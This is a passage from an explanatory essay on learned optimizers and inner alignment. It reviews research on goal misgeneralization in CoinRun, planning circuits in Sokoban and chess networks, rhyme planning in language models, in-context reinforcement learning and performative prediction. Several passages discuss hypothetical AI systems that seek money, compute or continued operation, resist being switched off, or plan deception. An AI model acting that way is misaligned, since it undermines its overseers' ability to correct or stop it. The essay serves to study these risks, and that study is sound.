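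This supports the commenter who said that the danger depends on the objective. The regression result still removes one reason for doubting that dangerous learned optimizers could exist. Before 2022, a sceptic could argue that an internal optimization algorithm is too inefficient or too unnatural for training to find. One participant in the dispute observed that the result counts against that argument but not against another, that training may favour optimizers that only try to fit data over optimizers that try to change the world. The participant expected someone to find optimizers that try to change the world in Decision Transformers, which are trained to produce actions that lead to a requested reward, but knew of no case at the time. Evidence that networks plan has to come from experiments on systems that act.

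### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the original paper on mesa-optimization, argues that "optimization" covers two clusters of things, selection and control. His prototypical example of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that builds a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. It can evaluate any candidate directly, earlier attempts don't alter the quality of later ones, and only the final choice matters. His prototypical example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies one path with only partial feedback and can't go back, so every adjustment matters.

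The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues includes selection and excludes control. Demski did not find this choice obviously right. A bottle cap performs neither selection nor control in any interesting sense, but a plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without any sign of a search. A guided missile has an objective and may even have a simple model of where its target is going, but it has no goal by this definition if it steers by formulas and doesn't compare options.

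Demski counts ordinary gradient descent as selection, so a network that fits a line over many layers counts as selection too. Each layer holds a candidate line that can be checked directly against the pairs in the prompt, and nobody acts on the intermediate guesses. A single layer is harder to classify as selection because it computes an answer directly from the data with a formula, as the missile's guidance does. But it isn't a controller either, because it doesn't steer anything.

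The steering forecaster selects among forecasts inside its model and uses the result to control what happens in the shop. Demski notes that using selection for control is the best way we know to build powerful controllers. A chess program, for example, has to play each game well without taking back moves, and it does so by searching through many possible moves before making each one.

Demski compares selection and control in such systems to a map and a territory. The search finds the best option according to the model, but the world determines how well that option turns out. Suppose the steering forecaster's model is wrong about the customers, and they ignore the 160 on the door. The search still correctly finds the best option according to the model, but the shop sells about 100 bags, and the squared error is about 3,600.

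The regression fitter scores lines on the pairs in the prompt, and its objective concerns those same pairs, so inaccurate pairs can't make it wrong by its own standard. The essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) draws a similar distinction with a pile of rocks. Someone can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh each one, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search there. The spreadsheet adds new sources of error, such as a scale that drifts or a mix-up over which rock an entry refers to. The prompt is like the pile of rocks for the fitter, but more like the spreadsheet for whoever reads its answer, because it may contain typing errors.

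Demski tried several ways to make his distinction precise and was not fully satisfied with any of them. The best was that selection is offline, so only the end result matters, while control is online, so each outcome matters as it happens. Natural selection is an awkward case, because he considers it selection although it happens in the real world. He also suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The shop's manager could reasonably judge the usefulness of even the fitting forecaster from the control view, since it has one chance each week to get the number right, but this wouldn't make the forecaster choose numbers for their effects.

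In 2020, Demski applied the distinction to learned optimizers. Mesa-searchers run an internal search, while mesa-controllers steer towards something by simpler means, as a thermostat does. Mesa-controllers can't plan to deceive anyone without a search through a model of the world, so they seem less worrying at first. But Demski also worried about a third possibility, a network that has learned to learn. Researchers had trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, and found that the agents kept getting better at new tasks after their weights were frozen. Such an agent might behave in ways its training never included, even if it doesn't search.

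Rohin Shah thought this was almost no evidence of search. The tasks were like a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where a good player tries each machine and then sticks with the best. This requires an agent to respond to what it observes, just as a Pong program has to respond to where the ball is. Demski largely accepted the point about the evidence but still came to expect inner alignment problems to be common.

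He also described how ordinary prediction can gradually become learning, without a new kind of system suddenly appearing. A weather predictor might learn that rain always lasts for two days. If the climate is less regular, the predictor has to learn that rain makes more rain likely, and it will then seem to learn from a single wet day. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the simplest solution may be a general procedure that works out the current pattern from recent days. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on longer and longer lists of tasks went through a similar progression.

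An inner learner trained on tasks where its outputs have effects can do better by choosing outputs for those effects. An agent at the slot machines learns a machine's odds only by playing it, so its outputs determine what data it gets, and it sometimes has to choose an action for the information it will bring. The regression fitter receives the same pairs whatever it predicts. Demski saw no reason why the inner learner in a reinforcement learning system should be any more agent-like than one in a text predictor, but this difference makes that hard to accept as a general rule. An inner learner can still become much better at learning, as the weather predictor does, without getting any closer to choosing outputs for their effects.

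### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't refer to search or to a represented objective. The system includes both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it acts on. For example, a team of builders, their materials and the building site together form an optimizing system, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the team rebuilds it in the morning. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

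Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps bring it back to √2, as long as the new value is within a good range of positive numbers. Flint claims that any starting number will do, but a negative one leads to −√2, and a very large one makes the steps overshoot further and further.

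The regression fitter also runs gradient descent, but it does not correct for a disturbance to its prediction. In the hand-built network from the 2022 paper, given the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) and test input 3, the output slots of the three tokens hold 1, 2 and −3 after one layer. This corresponds to w = 1 and a prediction of 3, which later layers normally bring to 6. If someone changes the test token's slot from −3 to −10, the prediction becomes 10. The later layers calculate their corrections only from the two example tokens, so they still add 3, and the prediction ends up at 13.

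The network recovers only if the disturbance is consistent across all three tokens. For example, if we overwrite the slots with −3, −6 and −15, the values for w = 5, the next layers move w to 3.5, then 2.75, and on towards 2, and the prediction returns to 6. The network stores its progress in the same slots that held the original data, so it has no separate memory of that data to correct itself by. It also has a fixed number of layers, so a disturbance near the end leaves too few layers to recover.

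By Flint's standard, this fitter is a very weak optimizing system. He said that a network that recognizes faces in a single forward pass is not an optimizing system. Critics of his definition have pointed out that some optimizers don't work by gradual improvement. A program can find the lowest point of a simple curve by solving an equation, and if someone changes a number halfway through the calculation, the answer will be wrong. Two regression fitters could therefore give identical predictions even though only one meets Flint's definition.

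The definition is more useful for systems that act on their surroundings. Flint compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with a ball that a robot is trying to move there. Both count as optimizing systems, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, only the robot can get the ball past it. The robot makes the system robust to many more disturbances, but it also adds new ways to break it, such as cutting a wire.

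Flint defines his version of retargetability as whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it send the ball to the top of the valley, but no change that small will make a ball on its own roll somewhere else. If we count the prompt as part of the system, the regression fitter is arguably retargetable by this test after all, because changing two numbers in the prompt makes it converge on a different line. Flint's test concerns where a system ends up, but nostalgebraist, whose test concerns the criterion by which it gets there, would reply that the fitter is still minimizing squared error and merely has new data.

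Flint also placed optimizing systems between Drexler's AI services in general, which include the face recognizer, and goal-directed agents, which include the robot. His example of something in between is a tree, which grows back after losing a branch but has no part that optimizes the rest. He argued that optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world.

For that purpose, where the target lies matters more than whether a system qualifies. The regression fitter's target is a set of numbers inside a network, which are discarded when the forward pass ends, while the steering forecaster's target is an empty shelf in the shop. If a rumour of plentiful flour calms the customers, and the forecaster learns that they now react only to figures above 150, it will still post 160, and they will still empty the shop. If they stop believing the notice on the door, a forecaster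 with a long enough horizon and other means of influence would look for another way to make sales predictable.

Flint's definition covers the whole system, so the shop as a whole can behave this way even if the forecaster does not search over consequences. A forecaster that only fits data could, in principle, settle into the same pattern if it retrains every week on sales that its own notices have influenced.

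## Have networks been found that plan over future states?

Yes, some networks plan over future states in games and text. A network trained on a box-pushing puzzle forms a route in its internal activations before it moves, and researchers changed its moves by editing that route. A chess network uses information about moves several turns ahead, and some language models select a rhyme before they write the line that ends in it. These networks are the closest known cases to a world-directed optimizer, although they plan only within a game or a text. Most of the evidence comes from studying the networks' internals, because behaviour can mislead us about a network's goals and about whether it searches.

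### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

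Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A network keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it had a goal its developers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined the same failure in their mazes with red doors. It could happen here because "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every training level.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere.

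Measuring how far an agent ignores the coin is hard, because a player who runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin, so theirs may have kept a weak attraction to coins.

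At least two very different programs would make the agent run to the end of the level. One represents the far end as a target and compares routes to it. The other has a few reflexes, such as moving right and jumping over anything in the way. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied CoinRun agents and found signs that an agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This is evidence against a goal about the coin, but it doesn't show whether the agent had a goal about the end of the level or no goal.

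A better test would be a level where the only route to the end starts with a long detour to the left. A planner should take the detour and a simple reflex to move right should fail, although a reflex to follow open passages might succeed. Each behavioural test rules out only some sets of reflexes, so researchers have looked for plans inside networks.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play the game, giving it rewards but no model of how the board responds to moves. DRC is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It solved more levels when it processed the opening position for a few extra steps before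 moving. This suggested that it was planning, but complicated reflexes might also benefit from extra time.

Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside an agent of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This is close to the definition of a world-directed optimizer, with the board as the world.

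Each layer of the network that Bush and colleagues studied keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. They trained linear probes, which multiply these numbers by fixed weights and add the results to score each of five possible answers. One probe predicted whether the next box to leave a square would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it again. Another made the same kind of prediction about the agent's path. The correct answers came from recordings of what the agent later did.

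A probe of this kind has only 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activations did far worse, so the network must have computed the predictions. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined into paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route and then switched to a longer one when that route turned out to be blocked. If the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows became more accurate during the wait.

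A network can contain information that it does not use, so a successful probe does not show that the plan controls the agent. To test this, researchers change the activations and see what the agent does. Suppose the activations for a square are just two numbers, (3, 1), and the probe's weights are (2, −1) for "up" and (−1, 2) for "down". The scores are 5 and −1, so the probe reads "up". Adding the "down" weights to the activations gives (2, 3), and the scores become 1 and 4. The arithmetic guarantees that the probe now reads "down", so researchers check whether the agent, which never uses the probe, now pushes the box down.

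Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one, and counted a level as a success only if the agent solved it by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type and compared the results with random edits of about the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe edit | Agent's path: random edit | Box's path: probe edit | Box's path: random edit |
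|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the network also rearranged the rest of the plan to fit the edit. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the plan representations appeared, which also suggests that it uses them to plan.

These were simple levels that the researchers had designed for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also edited several kinds of prediction and measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match.

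| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed behaviour, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts an edit as successful if it could steer the box or agent in at least one alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. The agent often did not follow edits that would have ruined the level.

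The third row shows why intervention is necessary. The probe predicted fairly well which box the agent would move next, but editing that prediction rarely changed the choice. With the probe alone, we might have concluded that the network plans by choosing a box first. The plan that drives its behaviour seems to consist mainly of the directions boxes will move.

### Does the Sokoban network search?

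A network could represent a single plan without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguished having a plan from searching, which means generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense. They had found no representation of how good a plan was. The extra time the network needed on a level also did not track how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve it.

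A year later, an overlapping team examined the weights and found something closer to a search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They could read parts of the plan directly from 59 of them, which they call path channels. For example, a high number in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network computed from the current board, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

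The weights show how the network forms a plan. The first layers mark a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Other weights then copy activity from each marked square to its neighbour, so one chain of squares grows forward from a box and another backward from a target. If a chain runs into a wall, the wall contributes a negative value that spreads back along the chain and erases it, which leaves room for another route. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

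The researchers tested this last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but after they removed the connections between the two channels, both stayed active. They also multiplied the weights that extend chains by 1.4, and the network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 board. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained independently.

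Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast it with the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues, which optimize a regression loss but do not act. They also argue that activity in the path channels works as a measure of value, since targets increase it and obstacles decrease it. Unlike the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every step, this activity does not reflect a path's length. The agent usually takes shorter paths only because their chains connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

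I think this is the best evidence so far for a learned optimizer that plans its actions. The network evaluates more than one route, discards those that fail and acts on what remains. It is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires. The targets influence how plans grow, but we haven't seen a separate objective that someone could replace without changing the search. A convincing test would change only the network's representation of where a target is and check whether a complete plan forms to the new location. The 2024 attempt to edit which target the network would fill next rarely worked, though those researchers had not yet identified the path channels.

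The Sokoban agent also has a habit that looks like an instrumental subgoal. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable times. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three quarters of the early circles. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still did so more often and walked in circles less. So the circles mostly serve to give the agent more time to compute.

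The agent may not have planned to gain time, though. Training rewarded networks that stalled while their plans were poor, and this could produce a habit of stalling without any prediction that it would help, much as the Pong program repeats whatever won in the past.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search that tries out moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million weights and chooses a move in one forward pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

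They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move. The network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so if it looks ahead, it might store information about the rook's move in the vector for h4.

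To find out, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where the original first move was no longer as good, and copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If this changes the output, the square held information the network used. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

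One attention head in layer 12 often carries information about the third move to the squares involved in the first. Removing a single link in this head, from the third move's destination to the first's, cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

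Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not claim that the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good options. Disrupting the third move of one option often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it compared them. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Certain attention heads responded to particular arrangements of moves, and some responded more strongly when checkmate was near, so the network may have learned a collection of special cases that together resemble a general search.

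The network sometimes plays the wrong move even when its look-ahead works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, this was the right move in a middle or late layer, but the network's final choice was wrong. They repeated the tests for look-ahead on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and got much the same results as on solved puzzles. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose.

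The final layers seem to favour safe play, whereas 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of edit raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed some puzzles it had solved before. The training objective did not cause the forgetting, since the search that had supplied the network's training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when the researchers ran it on forgotten puzzles.

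A network can therefore contain look-ahead without the network as a whole optimizing for the result its look-ahead favours. This matters for safety. Learned caution may suppress a planner inside a network, but a fairly small change can remove the caution and leave the planner intact. Behavioural tests can also miss look-ahead, just as they can wrongly suggest a goal in CoinRun.

The chess result is weaker evidence than the Sokoban one about whether planning arises on its own. Leela's network learned to predict the moves that a hand-written search selected, so its training strongly favored looking ahead. The Sokoban agent learned only from rewards.

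### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of poetry. In an example Anthropic published, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit".

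The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular word. Features for the rhyming word were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these features and inserted those for another word. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), this changed the ending only when they did it at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.

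A model might select a rhyme early without that choice affecting the rest of the line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore proposes a stricter test, in which the representation of a planned word has to influence both that word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". Some models pass the test in this case. They have features for "accountant" that lead them to write "an", and removing those features changes the output.

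Researchers in 2026 often call the two parts forward and backward planning. Forward planning means representing the target word early, and backward planning means choosing the intermediate words that lead to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights on rhymes and question answering, and reported evidence of implicit planning across this range.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). When they changed the rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models, which have 8 to 14 billion weights, the model ended the line with a new rhyme and also changed the words leading up to it. They then gave the model those changed words without editing its features and let it finish the line. If the words had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have used it, but it returned to the original rhyme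 nearly 60% of the time. They warn that this figure is somewhat inflated, because they used only examples where the model had rhymed successfully, but conclude that the models do not plan backward strongly.

Researchers also disagree about where the plan is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and that this ability emerges in larger models. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports an attempt to repeat Anthropic's intervention on open models, in which edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any test. The two results are compatible if the activations at the line break contain information about the rhyme that the model doesn't use, like the Sokoban network's information about its next box. The model could instead attend to the last word of the previous line when it produces the rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also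 work differently from the open models.

Rhymes may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a search for similar cases in computer code and cooking found no distinct features that researchers could edit in the same way. The paper attributes the rhyme features to the amount of poetry in the training text. It notes that models might still plan in other subjects in ways this method can't detect.

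Even in the strongest version of the rhyme result, the plan covers one line of text and the goal comes from the poem. A model trained to continue text predicts better if it represents how a rhyming line will end, because the people who wrote the poems in its training data often had an ending in mind. Choosing "rabbit" in advance requires predicting the text, but not what a reader will do after reading it.

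### What evidence would show a goal beyond the game?

The Sokoban agent's plan contains squares and directions. It can't contain the computer that runs the game or the people who might turn that computer off, because nothing in the network represents them. However good the agent became at Sokoban, it would have no reason to avoid being switched off. The same holds for the chess network. It is less clear whether language models are limited in this way, because they contain a great deal of information about the world and developers now use them to operate software. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, optimize a goal internally.

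Suppose a language model runs a delivery company's operations, and we suspect it has acquired the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible. To show this, researchers would first have to find the model's representation of something outside the text, such as how many parcels the company will deliver next month. They would then edit this prediction for one plan and leave everything else unchanged. If the model dropped the plan when they lowered the prediction and adopted it again when they raised it, that would be good evidence that the model chooses plans for their effect on deliveries.

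The evidence would be stronger if the same representation guided choices in different tasks, such as hiring drivers, writing to customers and planning routes. A system that had only learned good habits for each job would be less likely to behave consistently across tasks when one prediction changed. Researchers could also block every method that training had rewarded and see whether the system found a new one. To learn whether the goal extends beyond the current task, they could edit the system's prediction that it will still be running next week. If its behavior today changed while the task and instructions stayed the same, that would suggest its goal includes results after the task ends.

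Resistance to being switched off would be weaker evidence of planning, because a language model could be imitating stories about machines that resist. Imitated resistance can still do real damage, but developers would need a different remedy for a habit copied from text than for a planner that could find a new method when they removed the old one.

These experiments would be much harder than the ones on Sokoban. There, the researchers knew every possible move, so they could train a probe with five possible answers and check each one against the rest of the game. Nobody has a similar list for a system that works in a company, so researchers would have to guess what it might be predicting before they could look for it.

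## Can an in-context optimizer become one with goals about the world?

For a routine that fits lines to become a planner, something other than its skill at fitting lines has to change. The prompt might contain actions and rewards instead of number pairs, or the routine's predictions might affect the data it later has to fit. It might search over hypotheses complicated enough to contain agents, or the network around it might use the same machinery to choose actions. Researchers have trained many networks that learn from rewards in the prompt, but the case for the other three possibilities rests mostly on theory and argument.

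### Learning from rewards in the prompt

Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines. Machine A pays out on 60% of plays. Machine B pays out on either 90% or 10% of plays, and the agent considers both equally likely. With one play left, the agent should choose A, because B has only a 50% chance of paying out. With ten plays left, playing only A would bring in 6 payouts on average. Trying B once, then staying with it if it pays and switching to A if it doesn't, would bring in about 6.9. The agent accepts a slightly lower expected payout on the first play to get information that helps later, so trying B is a small instrumental subgoal.

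In 2016, two groups trained networks that learn to play such machines while their weights stay fixed. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a recurrent network its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. They trained the network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm over 20,000 episodes, each with a new pair of machines, then froze its weights. On new pairs, the networks from the five best of 100 training runs lost less reward on average than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible method here. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

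In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a similar network to maximize its total reward over a series of plays. They also reported results on problems with many more machines.

| Machines | Plays | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
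| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell behind on the largest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm, not from a limit on what the network could represent.

In 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues wrote that this research seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing work. But a network can explore without predicting what exploration will bring. UCB, for example, plays whichever machine has the highest value of

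average payout so far + c·√(2 log t / plays on this machine),

where t counts all plays and c is a constant. The second term is large for machines that the algorithm has rarely tried, so it tries them, although it never compares possible futures. A network that had learned a formula like this would gather information out of something like habit.

Training on prediction can produce the same ability. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved the full record of its attempts, from unskilled to skilled. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because the algorithm improves over time, the transformer has to predict that improvement to predict the actions well. When the researchers gave the transformer new tasks,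 with its weights frozen and its own earlier attempts in the prompt, its performance improved from episode to episode.

In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a nine-by-nine room. Each episode lasted 20 steps and started at the centre. The transformer learned the task almost optimally only if its context covered two to four episodes. A control model trained on experts' records, which contain no improvement to copy, failed to learn in most tasks.

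Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on sets of ten slot machines in which the odd-numbered machines were usually the good ones, then tested it on sets in which the even-numbered ones were. It did nearly as well as UCB, whereas the 2016 networks had worked well only on problems similar to those in training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that such networks identify the training task most like the new one and act as if it were that task. The transformers that memorized short lists of regression tasks did something similar.

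In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used an even simpler method. They trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. It explored new tasks even though they hadn't explicitly trained it to. The two slot machines show how this can happen. Before any plays, there is a 50% chance that B is the better machine. If the agent picks actions at random according to such predictions, it tries B half the time. After B fails once, the chance falls to 10%, so the agent picks B 10% of the time. This is Thompson sampling, which doesn't require the agent to forecast what the information will be worth. Moeini and colleagues note that the trained transformer provably does the equivalent under certain conditions.

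Krishnamurthy and colleagues objected in 2024 that researchers explicitly train these networks to behave like reinforcement learners. In their 2025 survey, Moeini and colleagues concede that this may be true of networks that learn by imitation, but reply that a network trained only on rewards has to find the routine itself. They also report a counterpart to the theorems about regression, Park and colleagues' 2024 proof that a single linear attention layer trained to minimize the reward it misses ends up implementing a known algorithm for making repeated decisions.

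A routine that learns from rewards is easier to redirect than a regression fitter, because the prompt supplies part of its objective. If the payouts move to different machines, it plays those instead. Its goals still extend only to the end of a single series of plays, as in training. Duan and colleagues reset their network's memory after each series, so nothing it did could affect the next. If a network were trained on long projects outside a game, money, computing power and staying in operation could all raise its total reward, and it could learn to seek them, whether by planning or by habit.

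Language models can also improve from rewards in the prompt, without special training for it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on puzzles that require combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each new prompt contained all its earlier attempts, with numerical scores labelled "Reward". GPT-4.1 also produced these scores, so it got no outside information. It solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the researchers took the best of many independent answers.

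Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all the rewards to zero. They also had models write abstracts for scientific papers published after the models' training ended, and rewarded similarity to the real abstracts. The scores kept rising over 200 rounds, which the models could not have achieved from memory alone. In one open model, 29% of the attention heads examined gave significantly more or less attention to highly rewarded responses, although this could partly reflect other differences between good and bad responses.

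A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions. The prompts called the numbers rewards and usually asked the model to try something new or improve on its best attempts. A capable model could do this without having learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. Song and colleagues report that, on slot-machine problems, language models often needed special help and still did worse than standard algorithms. That contrast suggests the models relied heavily on what they knew about puzzles and writing.

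Under either explanation, a prompt could give a model a goal about the world. For example, if a delivery company put each day's number of deliveries into the prompt as a reward, the model could raise that reward only by changing what happens outside the neural network.

### Predictions that change the data

A predictor that never sees a reward can also affect the world. If a bank's model forecasts that a borrower may not repay a loan, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions of this kind performative. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with weights θ, and measure the model by its average loss ℓ on those data:

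PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

θ appears twice in this formula. A model can lower the loss by predicting the data better or by making the data easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues' main example is a coin toss. There are two kinds of coin, x = 1 and x = −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. Take μ = ε = 0.2. If a developer starts with θ = 0 and repeatedly refits the model to the latest tosses, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. They call the model with θ = 0.25 performatively stable, because refitting it to the data it produces doesn't change it. A different model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, and they call that one performatively optimal.

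| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast of heads when x = 1 | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual share of heads when x = 1 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecasts are too high for these coins, but they make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. The flour shop's steering forecaster did the same thing more extremely.

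Ordinary training does not search for this solution. Gradient descent on already collected data treats the data as fixed, and the slope of the loss at θ = 0.25 is then zero. If we include the effect of θ on the coins, the slope is −0.1, so a larger θ would do better, but the training algorithm never computes this slope. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) distinguishes stable models, which do well in hindsight on the data they produced, from optimal models, which do well compared with what would have happened under other models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that find stable points converge on the model with the highest loss on the data it produces.

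An in-context fitter can go through the same cycle without retraining. If someone adds each new outcome to the prompt, each forecast influences the data used for the next one. The fitter may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but it doesn't choose that forecast for its effects.

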